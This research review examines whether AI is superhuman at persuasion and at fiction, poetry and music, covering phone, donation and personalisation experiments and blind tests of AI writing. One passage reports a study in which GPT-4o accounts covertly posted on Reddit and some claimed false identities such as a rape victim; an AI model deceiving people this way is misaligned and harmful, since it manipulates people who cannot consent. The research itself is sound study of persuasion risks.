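Speech removes most of AI's advantage in volume, because a listener can't skim a 300-word answer. In *The Sound of Persuasion* (*PNAS*, 2026), Ethan Busby of Brigham Young University and colleagues had AI telephone about 4,300 American adults. The calls lasted two to three minutes, according to a Russian newspaper report, Век's *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026). GPT-4o asked for the person's view on defence spending or aid to the poor, then offered several arguments for the opposite view. If it spoke for half the call at a normal rate of 150 words a minute, it would have said about 150 to 225 words in total, fewer than the unrestricted AI in the text experiments put into a single message.

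The calls still moved attitudes towards the AI's side on average. The experiment mainly compared male and female voices and found no overall difference between them, though callers with female voices did worse when they argued against gender stereotypes. Dolan (2026) reports in *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more* that opinions shifted more on defence than on aid to the poor. The result shows that AI can persuade by telephone without large amounts of text, but every caller was an AI, so it doesn't show how a human caller would have compared.

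*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) found a fairly large effect in longer spoken conversations. The researchers had 452 British adults talk with GPT-4o about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough, while a control group only recorded a short statement of their own views. They told the model which view to hold in two of the three versions, but never told it to persuade anyone, and they capped each reply at 125 tokens (somewhat under 100 words). When GPT-4o maintained that feminism hadn't gone far enough, opinions moved its way by the equivalent of 9.6 points on a 0 to 100 scale. When it maintained the opposite, they moved by 3.8 points. People who initially disagreed with the model moved further in the first case, but not detectably further in the second.

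The length limit was the same for both views, yet one effect was two and a half times as large as the other. The number of words is a poor explanation for that difference, and it can't be all that matters in persuasion. When GPT-4o argued that feminism had gone too far, it hedged and changed the subject more often, and it engaged with the reasons of only 24.5 percent of the people who disagreed, compared with 82.7 percent when it argued the other side. Good arguments for one view may have been easier to find, or people may have been more willing to report a shift in a socially approved direction.

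The most direct comparison of AI and human voices dates from 2024 and favours humans. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* reported that, among more than 3,800 Americans, spoken conversations with AI had 65 percent of the effect of conversations with people, and AI audio clips had 78 percent of the effect of human ones. Models have improved greatly since then, but nobody has repeated the contest between AI and expert humans by telephone, where the experts would spend far less time typing.

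### A pound for Save the Children

People can change their rating of a policy without giving anything up, so in their fourth experiment Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and the chance to donate any part of it to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from Appco UK, a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The researchers told Claude to explain concretely what a donation would achieve.

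People who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more than people who had an unrelated conversation, and those who talked to Claude gave 21.3 pence more. Dividing these two figures gives the headline claim that AI was more than three times as effective. That ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' own effect could plausibly have been anything from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The 14.7 pence difference between Claude and the canvassers is more reliable, with a 95 percent interval of 11.3 to 18.1 pence.

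The share of participants who donated was 6 percentage points higher with Claude than with the canvassers. The difference in how much donors gave was larger, with Claude's donors giving about 13 pence more on average. Participants also rated Claude higher than the canvassers on everything the researchers asked about, including empathy. People who have just been convinced may rate whoever convinced them more favorably, so these ratings are weak evidence of which tactic worked.

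The experiment's obvious weakness is its low stakes. Appco's donors had given an average of about £36.50 each, more than thirty times the entire bonus, and they gave their own money rather than money they had received minutes earlier. Canvassers may be much better at turning a reluctant passer-by into a regular donor than at persuading someone online to give a few more pence. The experiment also didn't include a slowed-down AI, so it is unclear whether Claude won through volume here too. Even so, the result weakens the suspicion that AI changes only what people say on surveys.

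### The dispute over "superhuman"

Tadepalli calls frontier AI superhuman at persuasion "on paper", and the case for the word is straightforward. Researchers chose a task, recruited some of the best people they could find, let them prepare and paid them to win. AI beat them by a wide margin, and did so again when the goal was to get money instead of changing opinions. The AI won by producing more relevant claims in less time, which still counts as superhuman, just as a calculator is superhuman at arithmetic even though its advantage is mostly speed. No human can write 300 words of pertinent argument in under a second.

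Linch (2026) reaches a much lower estimate in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings…*, written for the research organisation Forethought. Linch defines persuasion as any deliberate social influence that gets people to do what the persuader wants, including building relationships, winning over a mass audience, founding an ideology and deceiving people. Linch places current AI somewhere between the median human and the median professional, on a scale that extends to people like Bill Clinton in a room of voters. Linch gives more weight to how little AI persuasion is visible in the world than to the laboratory results, which suggest a higher position.

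The best argument for Linch's position is that the experiments removed most of what makes persuasion hard. Listeners were paid to stay, so the persuader never had to earn their attention. The Oxford researcher Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, considers earning attention much harder than being persuasive. The experiments also ended after one conversation, before trust or reputation could matter. Hackenburg and colleagues say that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the experts they tested, and that people may respond differently to someone they already know. The finding about volume also supports Linch's position. If AI wins because it can deliver more claims, its advantage should shrink in a negotiation or a television appearance, where a longer list of facts is often no help.

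But the lack of visible effects is weak evidence about how persuasive AI can be. Campaigns may not have used AI widely, people may ignore its messages, and successful manipulation may go unnoticed. Linch also discusses an experiment outside the laboratory, in which researchers in Zurich secretly posted arguments by GPT-4o on a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. The model's accounts ranked at about the 98th percentile of users. Some accounts claimed false identities, such as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. Linch thinks this dishonesty made the test more realistic, since anyone using AI for serious manipulation would presumably lie too.

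Much of the dispute is therefore about which task "superhuman" describes. On the definition used here, AI is superhuman at persuading willing strangers in short text conversations, when compared with debating champions and professional canvassers. The evidence doesn't support extending the term to persuasion as a whole, because nobody has tested AI against the best humans at most of what Linch includes. The text experiments refute one form of the claim that humans are already near the limit. With the same listeners and the same 14 minutes, the ceiling is at least 6 pp above what world-class debaters reached by typing.

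## Differences between people and what personalisation can add

A debater has to give the whole audience the same speech, and a novelist has to sell every reader the same book, even though some people would have responded better to something else. More skill can't fully solve this, because a change that wins over one person may put off another. An AI could avoid the problem by writing something different for each person. How much it would gain depends on how much people's responses differ and how well it can predict those differences.

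### One song for everyone, or one each

Suppose many people rate many songs. Person i's rating of song j is

average + q(j) + t(i, j) + noise,

where q(j) is the song's shared quality, t(i, j) is that person's private taste for it, and noise is whatever would change if the person rated the song again next week. Let S be the variance of shared quality and P the variance of private taste. The proportion of taste that people share is then s = S/(S + P).

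If the values are normally distributed, choosing the best of n songs for the whole audience gives a song that people like m(n)√S more than the average one, where m(n) is the best-of-n multiplier. Choosing each person's own favourite gives m(n)√(S + P), because private taste now counts as well. Dividing the personal gain by the common one leaves

√((S + P)/S) = 1/√s.

Personal choice makes the gain 1.41 times as large if people share half their taste, but only 1.05 times as large if they share 90 percent. A bigger catalogue raises both gains without changing their ratio, because the number of songs cancels out.

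In practice nobody knows another person's taste perfectly. If predictions of private taste have a correlation of r with the truth, only r²P of the private variance is predictable, and the gain becomes

m(n)√(S + r²P).

Mediocre predictions add little because the gain from personalisation depends on the square of r. A correlation of 0.5 captures a quarter of the private variance, so when people share half their taste, the ratio is 1.12, compared with 1.41 for perfect predictions.

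These formulas describe choosing among existing songs, but a composer who can write anything also faces a limit. *Aesthetic experience models human learning* describes musical pleasure as having many dimensions, such as tempo, harmony and the skill of the player. Suppose each listener has an ideal value on each dimension, and a song's rating falls below 10 by the square of its distance from those ideals. The best single song for everyone sits at the average ideal, and its average shortfall is the sum of the variances of the ideals across the dimensions. With four dimensions and a standard deviation of 0.7 on each, the shortfall is 4 × 0.49, or about 2 points, so no single song can average more than about 8. Personalising songs with predictions that have a correlation of 0.5 with each listener's ideals would remove a quarter of the shortfall and raise the ceiling to about 8.5.

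### How much taste people share

Two people may disagree about a painting because their tastes differ or because one of them was distracted. To tell these apart, researchers have people rate the same things twice. The psychologist Johannes Hönekopp used this method on facial attractiveness in 2006 and found that shared and private taste mattered about equally. In an online test with more than 35,000 visitors, agreement about attractive faces was also roughly 50 percent, according to Medical News Today.

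Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, applied Hönekopp's method to art. They had 95 young women rate 100 abstract paintings and 100 male faces on a 7-point scale, twice, a week apart. Among those who judged by their own taste, shared taste accounted for 64 percent of the stable variance for faces but only 26 percent for paintings. These figures rightly leave out differences in how generously people rate everything, since someone who gives every painting an extra point still has the same favourite.

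In *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*, Bruder, Frieler and Larrouy-Maestri (2024) ran a similar study with voices. They recorded 22 trained singers performing the same melodies in several styles, and 62 listeners rated the recordings twice. By contrast, *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* covers judgements that depend little on taste. When people rated the gender of unfamiliar faces, their ratings had an average correlation of 0.87 with their own earlier ratings and 0.79 with other people's. Dividing 0.79 by 0.87 gives a shared proportion of about 91 percent.

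| What people rated | Shared proportion | Gain from personal choice, perfect knowledge | Gain from personal choice, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender of faces | 91% | 1.05 times | 1.01 times |
| Attractiveness of male faces | 64% | 1.25 times | 1.07 times |
| Opera singing | 39% | 1.60 times | 1.18 times |
| Pop singing | 26% | 1.96 times | 1.31 times |
| Abstract paintings | 26% | 1.96 times | 1.31 times |

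The last two columns apply the formulas above, and each gain is relative to making one choice for everybody. For abstract paintings, choosing separately for each person from 10 candidates would do about as well as choosing one for everyone from roughly 500. The average painting scored 3.2 out of 7. If the ratings were normally distributed, the best single painting of the 100 would average about 4.9, while people's own favourites would average about 6.5. The true figure for favourites is probably a little lower, because nobody can give more than 7.

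Vessel, Maurer and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts*, compared a wider range of images. Bruder and colleagues used the 2018 data to measure agreement by correlating each person's ratings with the average of everyone else's. The correlations were 0.85 for faces, 0.60 for landscapes, about 0.4 for architecture and 0.31 for art. Squaring them gives roughly the share of all variation, including noise, that comes from shared taste, which is about 72 percent for faces and 10 percent for art. Chamberlain (2022), in *The interplay of objective and subjective factors in empirical aesthetics*, reports similar agreement of 66 percent for faces and 8 percent for art.

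Careless ratings don't seem to explain these differences. In a second experiment, the same people rated landscapes and building exteriors about equally reliably, but still agreed with each other more about landscapes. *Beautiful nature* (2018), from the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics, reports that the ranking also held when people had to press keys rapidly to keep a picture on the screen. Vessel suggests that people agree about faces and landscapes because these matter more for everyday decisions.

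Bruder and colleagues predicted that people would agree most about the most natural kinds of singing, so more about lullabies than pop, and more about pop than opera. But listeners agreed about opera as much as about lullabies. Half of them liked opera, and musically sophisticated listeners agreed more with the group about singing, though not about speech. Some shared taste may therefore be learned, in which case the ceiling on an artist's influence could rise as the audience learns the conventions.

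*Keypress-Based Musical Preference Is Both Individual and Lawful* reports that more than 80 percent of listeners ranked whole pieces of classical music in an order nobody else shared, and 70 percent did so for popular music. This is weak evidence that taste is overwhelmingly private, because even six pieces can be ranked in 720 ways, and two people who agree about nearly everything will often rank them differently.

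### Why averages hide private taste

The average opinion of a crowd can be very stable even if its members agree about little. *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure* reports that when researchers randomly split people's beauty ratings of images into two halves, the averages of the two halves had a correlation of 0.976. But one person's ratings had an average correlation of only about 0.40 with another's. The reliability of an average over k people, when any two of them have a correlation of c, is

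kc / (1 + (k − 1)c).

For abstract paintings, the average correlation between two people's ratings was about 0.2. With 48 raters, the Spearman-Brown formula then gives a reliability of 0.92 for the average rating, which matches what Leder and colleagues found. A reward model trained on average ratings could therefore predict those averages almost perfectly and still predict any one person's ratings poorly.

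The shared proportion also depends on which works people compare. Leder and colleagues deliberately chose paintings and faces that varied widely in appeal, which makes shared taste look more important. If an AI discards every weak candidate, the rest differ less in shared quality, and private taste matters more. For example, halving the standard deviation of shared quality for faces would cut the shared proportion from 64 to 31 percent and raise the value of perfect personal choice from 1.25 to 1.80 times. Personalisation may therefore become more useful as AI gets better at the qualities everyone likes.

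### A small gain in persuasion

The same model can describe persuasion if we replace ratings with changes in attitude. Some arguments work better than others on everyone, and some may work better on particular people. Microtargeting, or fitting messages to individuals or small groups, works only if people respond differently to the same message. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* notes that researchers dispute how much people's responses differ.

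Hackenburg and colleagues tried three kinds of personalisation in their *Science* experiments on 707 political issues. In the first, they added people's initial ratings and written reasons to a model's prompt. In the second, they fine-tuned models on conversations labelled with this information and nine further facts, such as age and party. In the third, they gave all of this information to the reward model that chose among possible replies. Personalisation added 0.43 pp on average (95 percent interval 0.22 to 0.64), which is about 5 percent of the average effect of 9.4 pp. None of the methods added more than 1 pp in any experiment.

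The gain may be this small because people respond to arguments in much the same way, which leaves little to personalise. Or people may differ a lot, but the models knew too little about which argument suited whom. To see why it matters which explanation is right, suppose an AI chooses among 12 arguments whose shared effects have a standard deviation of 2 pp. Each row below would produce the observed gain of 0.43 pp.

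| Standard deviation of private effects | Correlation of the AI's predictions with them | Gain if the AI predicted them perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 pp | 1.00 | 0.4 pp |
| 2 pp | 0.53 | 1.4 pp |
| 5 pp | 0.21 | 5.5 pp |

Personalisation is already at its ceiling in the top row, whereas in the bottom row it could still add more than 5 percentage points, and the AI has achieved only a small part of the possible gain. We can't tell from the average gain alone which row is closer to the truth.

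The 0.43 pp measures only the value of knowing more about people in advance, because models without the extra information could still tailor their replies by reading what people wrote and answering their objections. If long lists of claims persuade mainly because one of the claims suits the listener, they already provide some of the benefit of personalisation.

In May 2024, Argyle and colleagues tested personalisation without conversation in two experiments with about 3,700 Americans, one on immigration and one on school education. Some participants read a generic message written by GPT-4, and others read one it had tailored to their personal traits and political views. Both kinds of message moved attitudes by roughly 2.5 to 4 pp, with no clear difference between them. The experiments could reliably detect differences of about 1.5 pp or more, so they would probably have missed a gain of 0.43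 pp, which would take about twelve times as many people to detect.

Argyle and colleagues also had a model summarise the main argument of each message in a sentence. The personalised and generic messages made largely the same arguments but presented them differently. Better arguments in one group therefore can't explain the result, but the experiments also hardly tested whether different people need different arguments. Argyle and colleagues suggest that personalisation might work better with some piece of background information that is hard to obtain.

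In Chen and colleagues' experiments with newer models, people changed their minds slightly more in conversations where the AI tailored its messages or asked personal questions. These associations were about a fifth as strong as the association with suggesting an action. Chen and colleagues did not randomise the tactics, so people who were already being persuaded may have revealed more about themselves.

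### Thirty choices about how to write a message

*Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) combined 1,149 studies, with 280,591 participants, of 30 choices in writing persuasive messages, such as whether to tell a story, use humour, frighten people or mention the other side's arguments. The typical difference in persuasiveness between the two versions of a message was a correlation of about 0.10, or a fifth of a standard deviation.

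If attitudes have a standard deviation of 20 points, a fifth of a standard deviation is 4 points, which is more than most of the improvements to AI persuasion that researchers have measured. But for 28 of the 30 choices, the range of effects to expect in a new study included zero, so the version that usually worked better could easily do worse. Giving more evidence was one of the two exceptions, which fits the results on information in AI conversations. The other was a sales technique called disrupt-then-reframe, in which the persuader briefly confuses people and then gives them a reason to agree.

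An AI that knows when to use which version gains less from any single choice than this much variation suggests. Taking typical figures from the review, suppose the advantage of stories over plain arguments averages 0.10 and varies between situations with a standard deviation of about 0.13. Always telling stories gains 0.10 over plain arguments, while always using whichever version would work better gains about 0.12. To gain much more, an AI would have to combine many such choices or choose among many more versions.

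People have not been good at predicting when each version of a message works. O'Keefe and Hoeken looked at effects under particular conditions, such as a certain kind of audience or request. Even when they took the most favourable condition for each choice, the typical effect rose by only 0.06, and some of that rise must be luck, since they were picking the largest of several estimates. Matching a message to the recipient's culture had an average effect of 0.07. These averages cover whole groups, so they don't show how much individuals within a group differ. They also compare messages with each other, and two very persuasive versions can differ only slightly, so the review doesn't imply a low ceiling on persuasion itself.

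### Psychological targeting and its critics

The best-known evidence that personalisation works comes from Facebook. *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (2017) reports three field experiments that reached more than 3.5 million people. The researchers used people's Facebook likes to infer how extraverted or open to experience they were, and showed them advertisements written for that personality. Matched advertisements got up to 40 percent more clicks and up to 50 percent more purchases than mismatched or unpersonalised ones.

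These percentages are less at odds with the gain of 0.43 pp than they appear, because few people click on any given advertisement. If 3 in 1,000 people would normally click, a 40 percent increase adds 1.2 people per 1,000, or 0.12 pp. That can be worth a lot to a company with millions of potential customers, but it doesn't show that personalisation strongly influences any one of them.

Critics objected that Facebook tries to show each advertisement to the users most likely to respond to it, rather than to random people. Those who saw a matched advertisement may therefore have differed from those who saw a mismatched one in ways unrelated to the wording. This is a serious problem for the estimate of how much the matching achieved. *Utilizing Social Media Data for Psychoanalysis to Study Human Personality*, a more favourable commentary, points out that success depends on how well the system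 predicts personality, and that the researchers never claimed to be able to target everyone.

Comparing matched messages with mismatched ones also exaggerates the benefit of personalisation, because the realistic alternative is the best single message for everyone. In the model of shared and private taste, a work chosen for the wrong person keeps only the part of its appeal that everyone shares, so its gain is √s times that of the best common choice, where s is the shared fraction of taste. If half of taste is shared, the mismatched work has 0.71 times the gain of the common one, and the matched work has 1.41 times. The matched work's gain is therefore twice that of the mismatched work but only 41 percent more than that of the common one.

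*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) found part of this pattern in appeals for donations. Messages written for the wrong kind of person consistently did worse than generic ones, while messages written for the right kind did better in only one of the two studies.

Other experiments have found benefits from matching. In four studies with a total of 1,788 people, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, found that messages ChatGPT had tailored to people's psychological profiles were more influential than messages without personalisation. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, found that pop-up warnings didn't remove the advantage of political advertisements tailored to personality, so the advantage doesn't seem to depend on secrecy.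 *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes the research on language models as mixed. GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponent, but large studies have found little benefit over a strong generic prompt. The large studies deserve more weight in estimating the average gain, though they tested only a few kinds of personal information.

### The right persuader for each listener

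Some people expect AI to become far more persuasive than any human by combining the abilities of many persuaders. Any one preacher, salesperson or cult leader fails with most people, but most people may be susceptible to at least one of them. An AI that could imitate them all, and knew which one to imitate for each listener, might then succeed with almost everyone.

An AI that could imitate any human persuader would do at least as well as the best one, because it could imitate that person every time. It would do better if different listeners respond best to different persuaders, but how much better depends on how much the persuaders' successes overlap. Suppose 20 persuaders each succeed with 10 percent of listeners. If their successes are independent, about 88 percent of listeners would give in to at least one of them. If the same 10 percent give in to all of them, an AI that could imitate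 all 20 would still succeed with only 10 percent.

Differences in how persuadable people are therefore don't help the AI unless they depend on who is talking. In the experiments with expert humans, the 56 elite debaters achieved an average of about 8 pp. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the debaters' average effects varied little (a standard deviation of 0.7 pp), so the best of them would be expected to reach about 9.6 pp. Now suppose each debater also suits some listeners better than others, and these differences in fit have a standard deviation of 2.5 pp. Pairing every listener with the right debater would then achieve about 14 pp, the same as the unrestricted AI. With a standard deviation of 5 pp, perfect pairing would achieve nearly 20 pp, but pairing based on predictions of fit that had a correlation of only 0.3 with the truth would achieve about 12 pp.

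Nobody knows how much the fit between persuader and listener varies. Hackenburg and colleagues' statistical model accounts for differences in how good persuaders are and how easily listeners are moved, but not for how well a particular persuader suits a particular listener. Differences in fit mostly cancel out in a persuader's average, so the small differences between debaters don't rule them out. Obvious characteristics of listeners may not predict fit well. Of 14 characteristics, including demographic, political and psychological ones, only listeners' initial attitude and knowledge of the issue clearly changed the AI's lead over humans. But that comparison pools all the human persuaders, so it could miss a listener who responds unusually well to one of them.

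*How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) has more direct evidence, from a field experiment during the 2024 American elections. The researchers assigned people to follow particular creators, and found no detectable difference in how much creators in the same group influenced political preferences. But the effects were larger among people who rated their creators as trustworthy and felt connected to them, as we would expect if fit mattered more than general skill. People gave these ratings after watching, so they may have come to trust a creator because they had been persuaded. When the researchers predicted the ratings from characteristics measured before people watched, the results were similar but less precise.

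Even if fit between speaker and listener matters a lot, an AI may be unable to copy it. A soldier may listen to another soldier because of what they have both been through, and a parishioner may trust a priest after years of acquaintance. An AI could reproduce their words, but it would have to lie to claim their experience. Cult leaders have followers who sought them out, so their success with those people doesn't show that the same methods would work on similar people who hadn't.

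A good test of the argument would have each listener talk with several persuaders, and with each persuader about several issues. Repeating the pairing, like rating a painting twice, would separate lasting fit from luck. Researchers could use the early conversations to predict which persuader would suit each listener best, then randomly assign each listener either that persuader or the one with the best overall record.

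The argument holds only if the matched persuaders win that comparison. Beating badly matched ones isn't enough. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, about 1,600 conversations in each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a 2-point advantage. Researchers could then repeat the test with an AI imitating the same persuaders. If matching helped with the humans but not with their imitations, the advantage probably came from who the persuaders were, and combining their techniques would not give an AI the same reach.

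## Art, fiction and music made by AI

AI can already imitate poets and novelists well enough for researchers to run blind tests, in which people judge works without knowing who or what made them. People might prefer AI work to typical human work, to the best human work, or to anything they have ever seen. Most experiments so far have tested only the first of these, and as with persuasion, beating typical human work is weak evidence about a ceiling.

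### Poems by ChatGPT and by famous poets

One well-known test, Porter and Machery's *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024), did use great artists. It compared ChatGPT 3.5, an old model even then, with ten famous poets, including T. S. Eliot. People with no expertise in poetry read poems by these poets and poems ChatGPT had written in their styles, and identified the source correctly 46.6 percent of the time. Over 16,340 judgments, guessing would almost always give a score within one percentage point of 50 percent, so readers could tell the two kinds of poem apart to some extent, but tended to mistake each kind for the other.

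Nature Asia describes a second experiment, in which 696 other people rated poems on 14 qualities, such as beauty, emotion and originality. Those who were told nothing about who wrote the poems rated ChatGPT's higher than the human poets'. Porter and Machery suggest that ChatGPT's poems were plainer and easier to follow, and that readers mistook the difficulty of the human poets' work for a machine's incoherence. The computer scientist Ernest Davis takes a harsher view of ChatGPT's poems in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024).

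Davis and the readers could both be right. A commenter on Max Read's essay *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?* recalls that in the 1920s the critic I. A. Richards gave Cambridge students poems without the poets' names. The students consistently preferred the mediocre poems and dismissed the difficult ones as incoherent. A mediocre human poet could therefore probably have beaten Eliot in Porter and Machery's test too, so ChatGPT's win is not evidence of superhuman skill.

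### Fiction in the style of prizewinners

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) used more demanding readers. They hired 28 writers from top American master of fine arts (MFA) programmes to write up to 450 words in the style of award-winning authors, such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, including 20 sample excerpts from each author. The researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, leaving out the passages the writers had to recreate. The MFA writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI excerpts in pairs, though no writer judged their own.

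Chakrabarty and colleagues report odds ratios, which look more dramatic than the underlying choices. They divide the odds that readers choose the AI excerpt by the odds that they choose the human one. If readers choose AI with probability p, this ratio is

[p / (1 − p)]².

General readers' ratio of 5.42 for the fine-tuned model's writing therefore means they chose it about 70 percent of the time. The table converts all the ratios this way.

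| Readers and question | AI given instructions and samples | AI trained on the author's books |
|---|---|---|
| MFA writers: which is better written? | 27% chose AI | 58% chose AI |
| General readers: which is better written? | 57% | 70% |
| MFA writers: which is closer to the author's style? | 29% | 74% |
| General readers: which is closer to the author's style? | 51% | 80% |

The human competitors in this experiment were talented writers imitating authors such as Rushdie, who did not compete themselves. The fine-tuned models had trained on everything an author had published, while the writers received 20 excerpts. The experiment therefore shows that AI can beat skilled human imitators over about a page, but not whether it could beat the authors they imitated.

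Even the fine-tuned models seem to have had room to improve. The MFA writers chose these models' excerpts only 58 percent of the time, but they agreed strongly about which excerpt was better. Their Fleiss' kappa of 0.67 implies that any two writers would have made the same choice in about 84 percent of pairs of excerpts. Some AI excerpts were therefore clearly better than the ones they were paired with, and others were clearly worse. Each fine-tuned model wrote only one excerpt, so drafting several and keeping the best would probably have raised its share of wins.

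### Five passages in a newspaper quiz

A quiz in the New York Times in March 2026 came closer to testing AI against acclaimed authors. Its makers, Kevin Roose and Stuart A. Thompson (FlowingData, 2026), had Claude Opus 4.5 choose passages of strong human writing and write its own version of each. Readers picked the one they preferred from each pair. *Problems with AI prose*, an essay critical of Claude's writing, lists the results for each pair.

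| Human passage | Share who preferred Claude's version |
|---|---|
| Cormac McCarthy, *Blood Meridian* | 50% |
| Ursula K. Le Guin, *A Wizard of Earthsea* | 49% |
| Carl Sagan, *The Demon-Haunted World* | 65% |
| Hilary Mantel, *Wolf Hall* | 44% |
| Elizabeth Bishop, "The Fish" | 48% |

According to Chakrabarty and colleagues, more than 86,000 readers took the quiz and 54 percent preferred the AI writing. However, the average share preferring AI across the five pairs is only 51 percent, or 48 percent without the Sagan pair. Each pair's share is very precise because so many readers took part. But there were only five pairs, and their results differ enough to give the average a standard error of about 3.6 points, so the quiz is best read as a tie.

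The passages that tied with McCarthy and Mantel were only a few sentences long; a tie on whole novels would be remarkable. The writer Ben Mauk objects that nobody goes to a bookshop to buy a paragraph. The blogger mleddy (2026), in *AI or Humans?*, adds that the AI chose the human writing it was compared with, and that some of the human samples weren't especially good. *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?* (Farrell, 2026) used whole stories, two by ChatGPT-4o and one by the novelist Alberto Moravia, but had only 20 readers. Because two of the three stories were by AI, about 13 of the 20 readers would name an AI story as their favourite even if they chose at random.

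Close readers of the quiz also disagreed. *Problems with AI prose* praises McCarthy's comparison of war to stone because it works in several ways at once, since both endure, both existed before people, and neither depends on what people think. Claude's version of Le Guin claims that every remedy has a cost, but its example is a fever that goes down and rises again somewhere else, which is not really a cost of the remedy. But one commenter thought Claude's version of Mantel was really good and found three layers of meaning in it.

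### Stories, pictures and songs by lesser-known people

Tests against less acclaimed human work tend to favour AI more clearly. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’* (2026) reports on an experiment by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University, with 1,682 participants and six short stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT on similar themes. Readers often rated ChatGPT's stories higher, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. Chu and Liu (2024) found that ChatGPT's stories were often just as absorbing and persuasive as stories that social scientists had used in their research, though those are a modest standard for fiction.

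Pictures show a similar pattern. In *Understanding how personality traits, experiences, and attitudes shape negative bias*, participants couldn't reliably tell AI images from human-made ones, and liked the AI images more. A different selection of human images could have reversed that preference.

Research on music has often tested whether listeners can spot AI songs. This doesn't measure whether they like them, since people may enjoy a song they can tell is artificial or be bored by one they think is human. *Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025) played people one human song and one that ordinary users had made with Suno, a commercial song generator. Listeners were better at picking out the AI song when the two were similar, and they relied mainly on the vocals and on technical flaws.

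### What charts and streaming figures can show

Listening figures are useful because people choose the songs themselves. Barmack (2026), in *Apple Music's Big AI Test*, reports that a third of newly uploaded music is synthetic, but that synthetic music gets less than 0.5 percent of listening. KOTA Radio's *Music industry fends off flood of AI music 'stealing' the charts* (2026) reports that AI music accounts for about 44 percent of daily "downloads" on the streaming service Deezer, which probably means uploads.

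The comparison in Barmack's figures exaggerates the gap, because most listening may be to older songs. If new uploads get a tenth of all listening, AI's 0.5 percent of the total would be 5 percent of listening to new music, and the average AI song would get about a tenth as many plays as the average new human song. That gap would still be large, but it is weak evidence of what AI can do at its best. Many AI songs presumably come from people who spent a few minutes on them and never promoted them, while the human average includes stars backed by record companies.

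A few AI songs have done very well. *AI Music Ecosystem Expands as Major Labels, Streaming Platforms, and Legal Firms* (ArtistDirect, 2026) describes one that passed five million streams on Spotify within weeks and topped the Swedish Top 50. *Major labels call for AI slop songs to be banned* (Tate, 2026) reports that major record companies called in July 2026 for charts around the world to exclude AI songs. If they succeed, the charts will no longer show how popular AI music is.

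### The Music Lab experiment

A number one song may not be much better than its rivals. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a website where 14,341 people could listen to 48 unknown songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they wanted. They randomly assigned people either to an independent group, who saw only the song and band names, or to one of eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. All the worlds began with the same songs and no downloads, so any differences between them came from chance and from people's influence on one another.

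Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the independent group. In the eight worlds, popular songs became more popular and unpopular ones less so, and the winners varied from world to world. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment, which listed the songs by popularity instead of showing them in an unranked grid. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

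A simple model shows how much luck can achieve. Suppose all 48 songs are equally good, and each visitor downloads one song, choosing it with a probability proportional to one plus its previous downloads. If visitors ignored one another, every song would end up with about 2.1 percent of downloads. Under this rule, early luck feeds on itself. After many visitors, the expected share of the leading song is

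(1/48) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/48),

or about 9.3 percent, more than four times its equal share. The expected share of the song in last place is only about 0.04 percent. Anyone who saw only the final chart would conclude, wrongly, that the top song was far better than the bottom one.

Quality also has a limited direct effect on popularity. A song's downloads are the number of people who try it multiplied by the share of them who then download it, and that share can't exceed 100 percent. If 40 percent of the people who try a song already download it, improving the song could multiply its downloads by at most 2.5, unless more people tried it. Exposure can differ between songs by a factor of thousands, though better songs earn some of that exposure because people recommend them.

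A later analysis of the Music Lab data, which MIT News describes, also split the decision to download into two steps. The researchers found a clear measure of quality that was consistent across all the worlds, and argued that the website's layout may have caused as much of the unpredictability as social influence did. This strengthens the case that quality is real, but it doesn't make hits much easier to predict, because commercial services also decide which songs people see first.

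Because luck plays such a large part in which songs become hits, the easiest way for AI to get more hits is to release more songs. ArtistDirect reports that more than 50,000 AI songs reach Deezer every day. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of becoming a hit, there would be a new AI hit about every 20 days, even if the songs never improved. The Swedish number one is therefore good evidence that listeners will accept an AI song, but not that AI writes better songs than people do.

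### Complexity, boredom and sameness

There are also reasons to expect enjoyment itself to level off. In the early 1970s, the psychologist Daniel Berlyne proposed that as a work becomes more complex, novel or surprising, pleasure rises and then falls, in an upside-down U. He thought moderate stimulation activates a reward system in the brain, while stronger stimulation also activates an aversive system that eventually outweighs it. The model of musical taste in which a song's rating falls with its squared distance from the listener's ideal has the same shape. An artist who adjusts only a work's complexity can't push enjoyment above the curve's peak, but a better tune or a more moving story might raise the peak itself. The upside-down U is more a useful idea than a law, since later experiments have found it in some settings and not in others.

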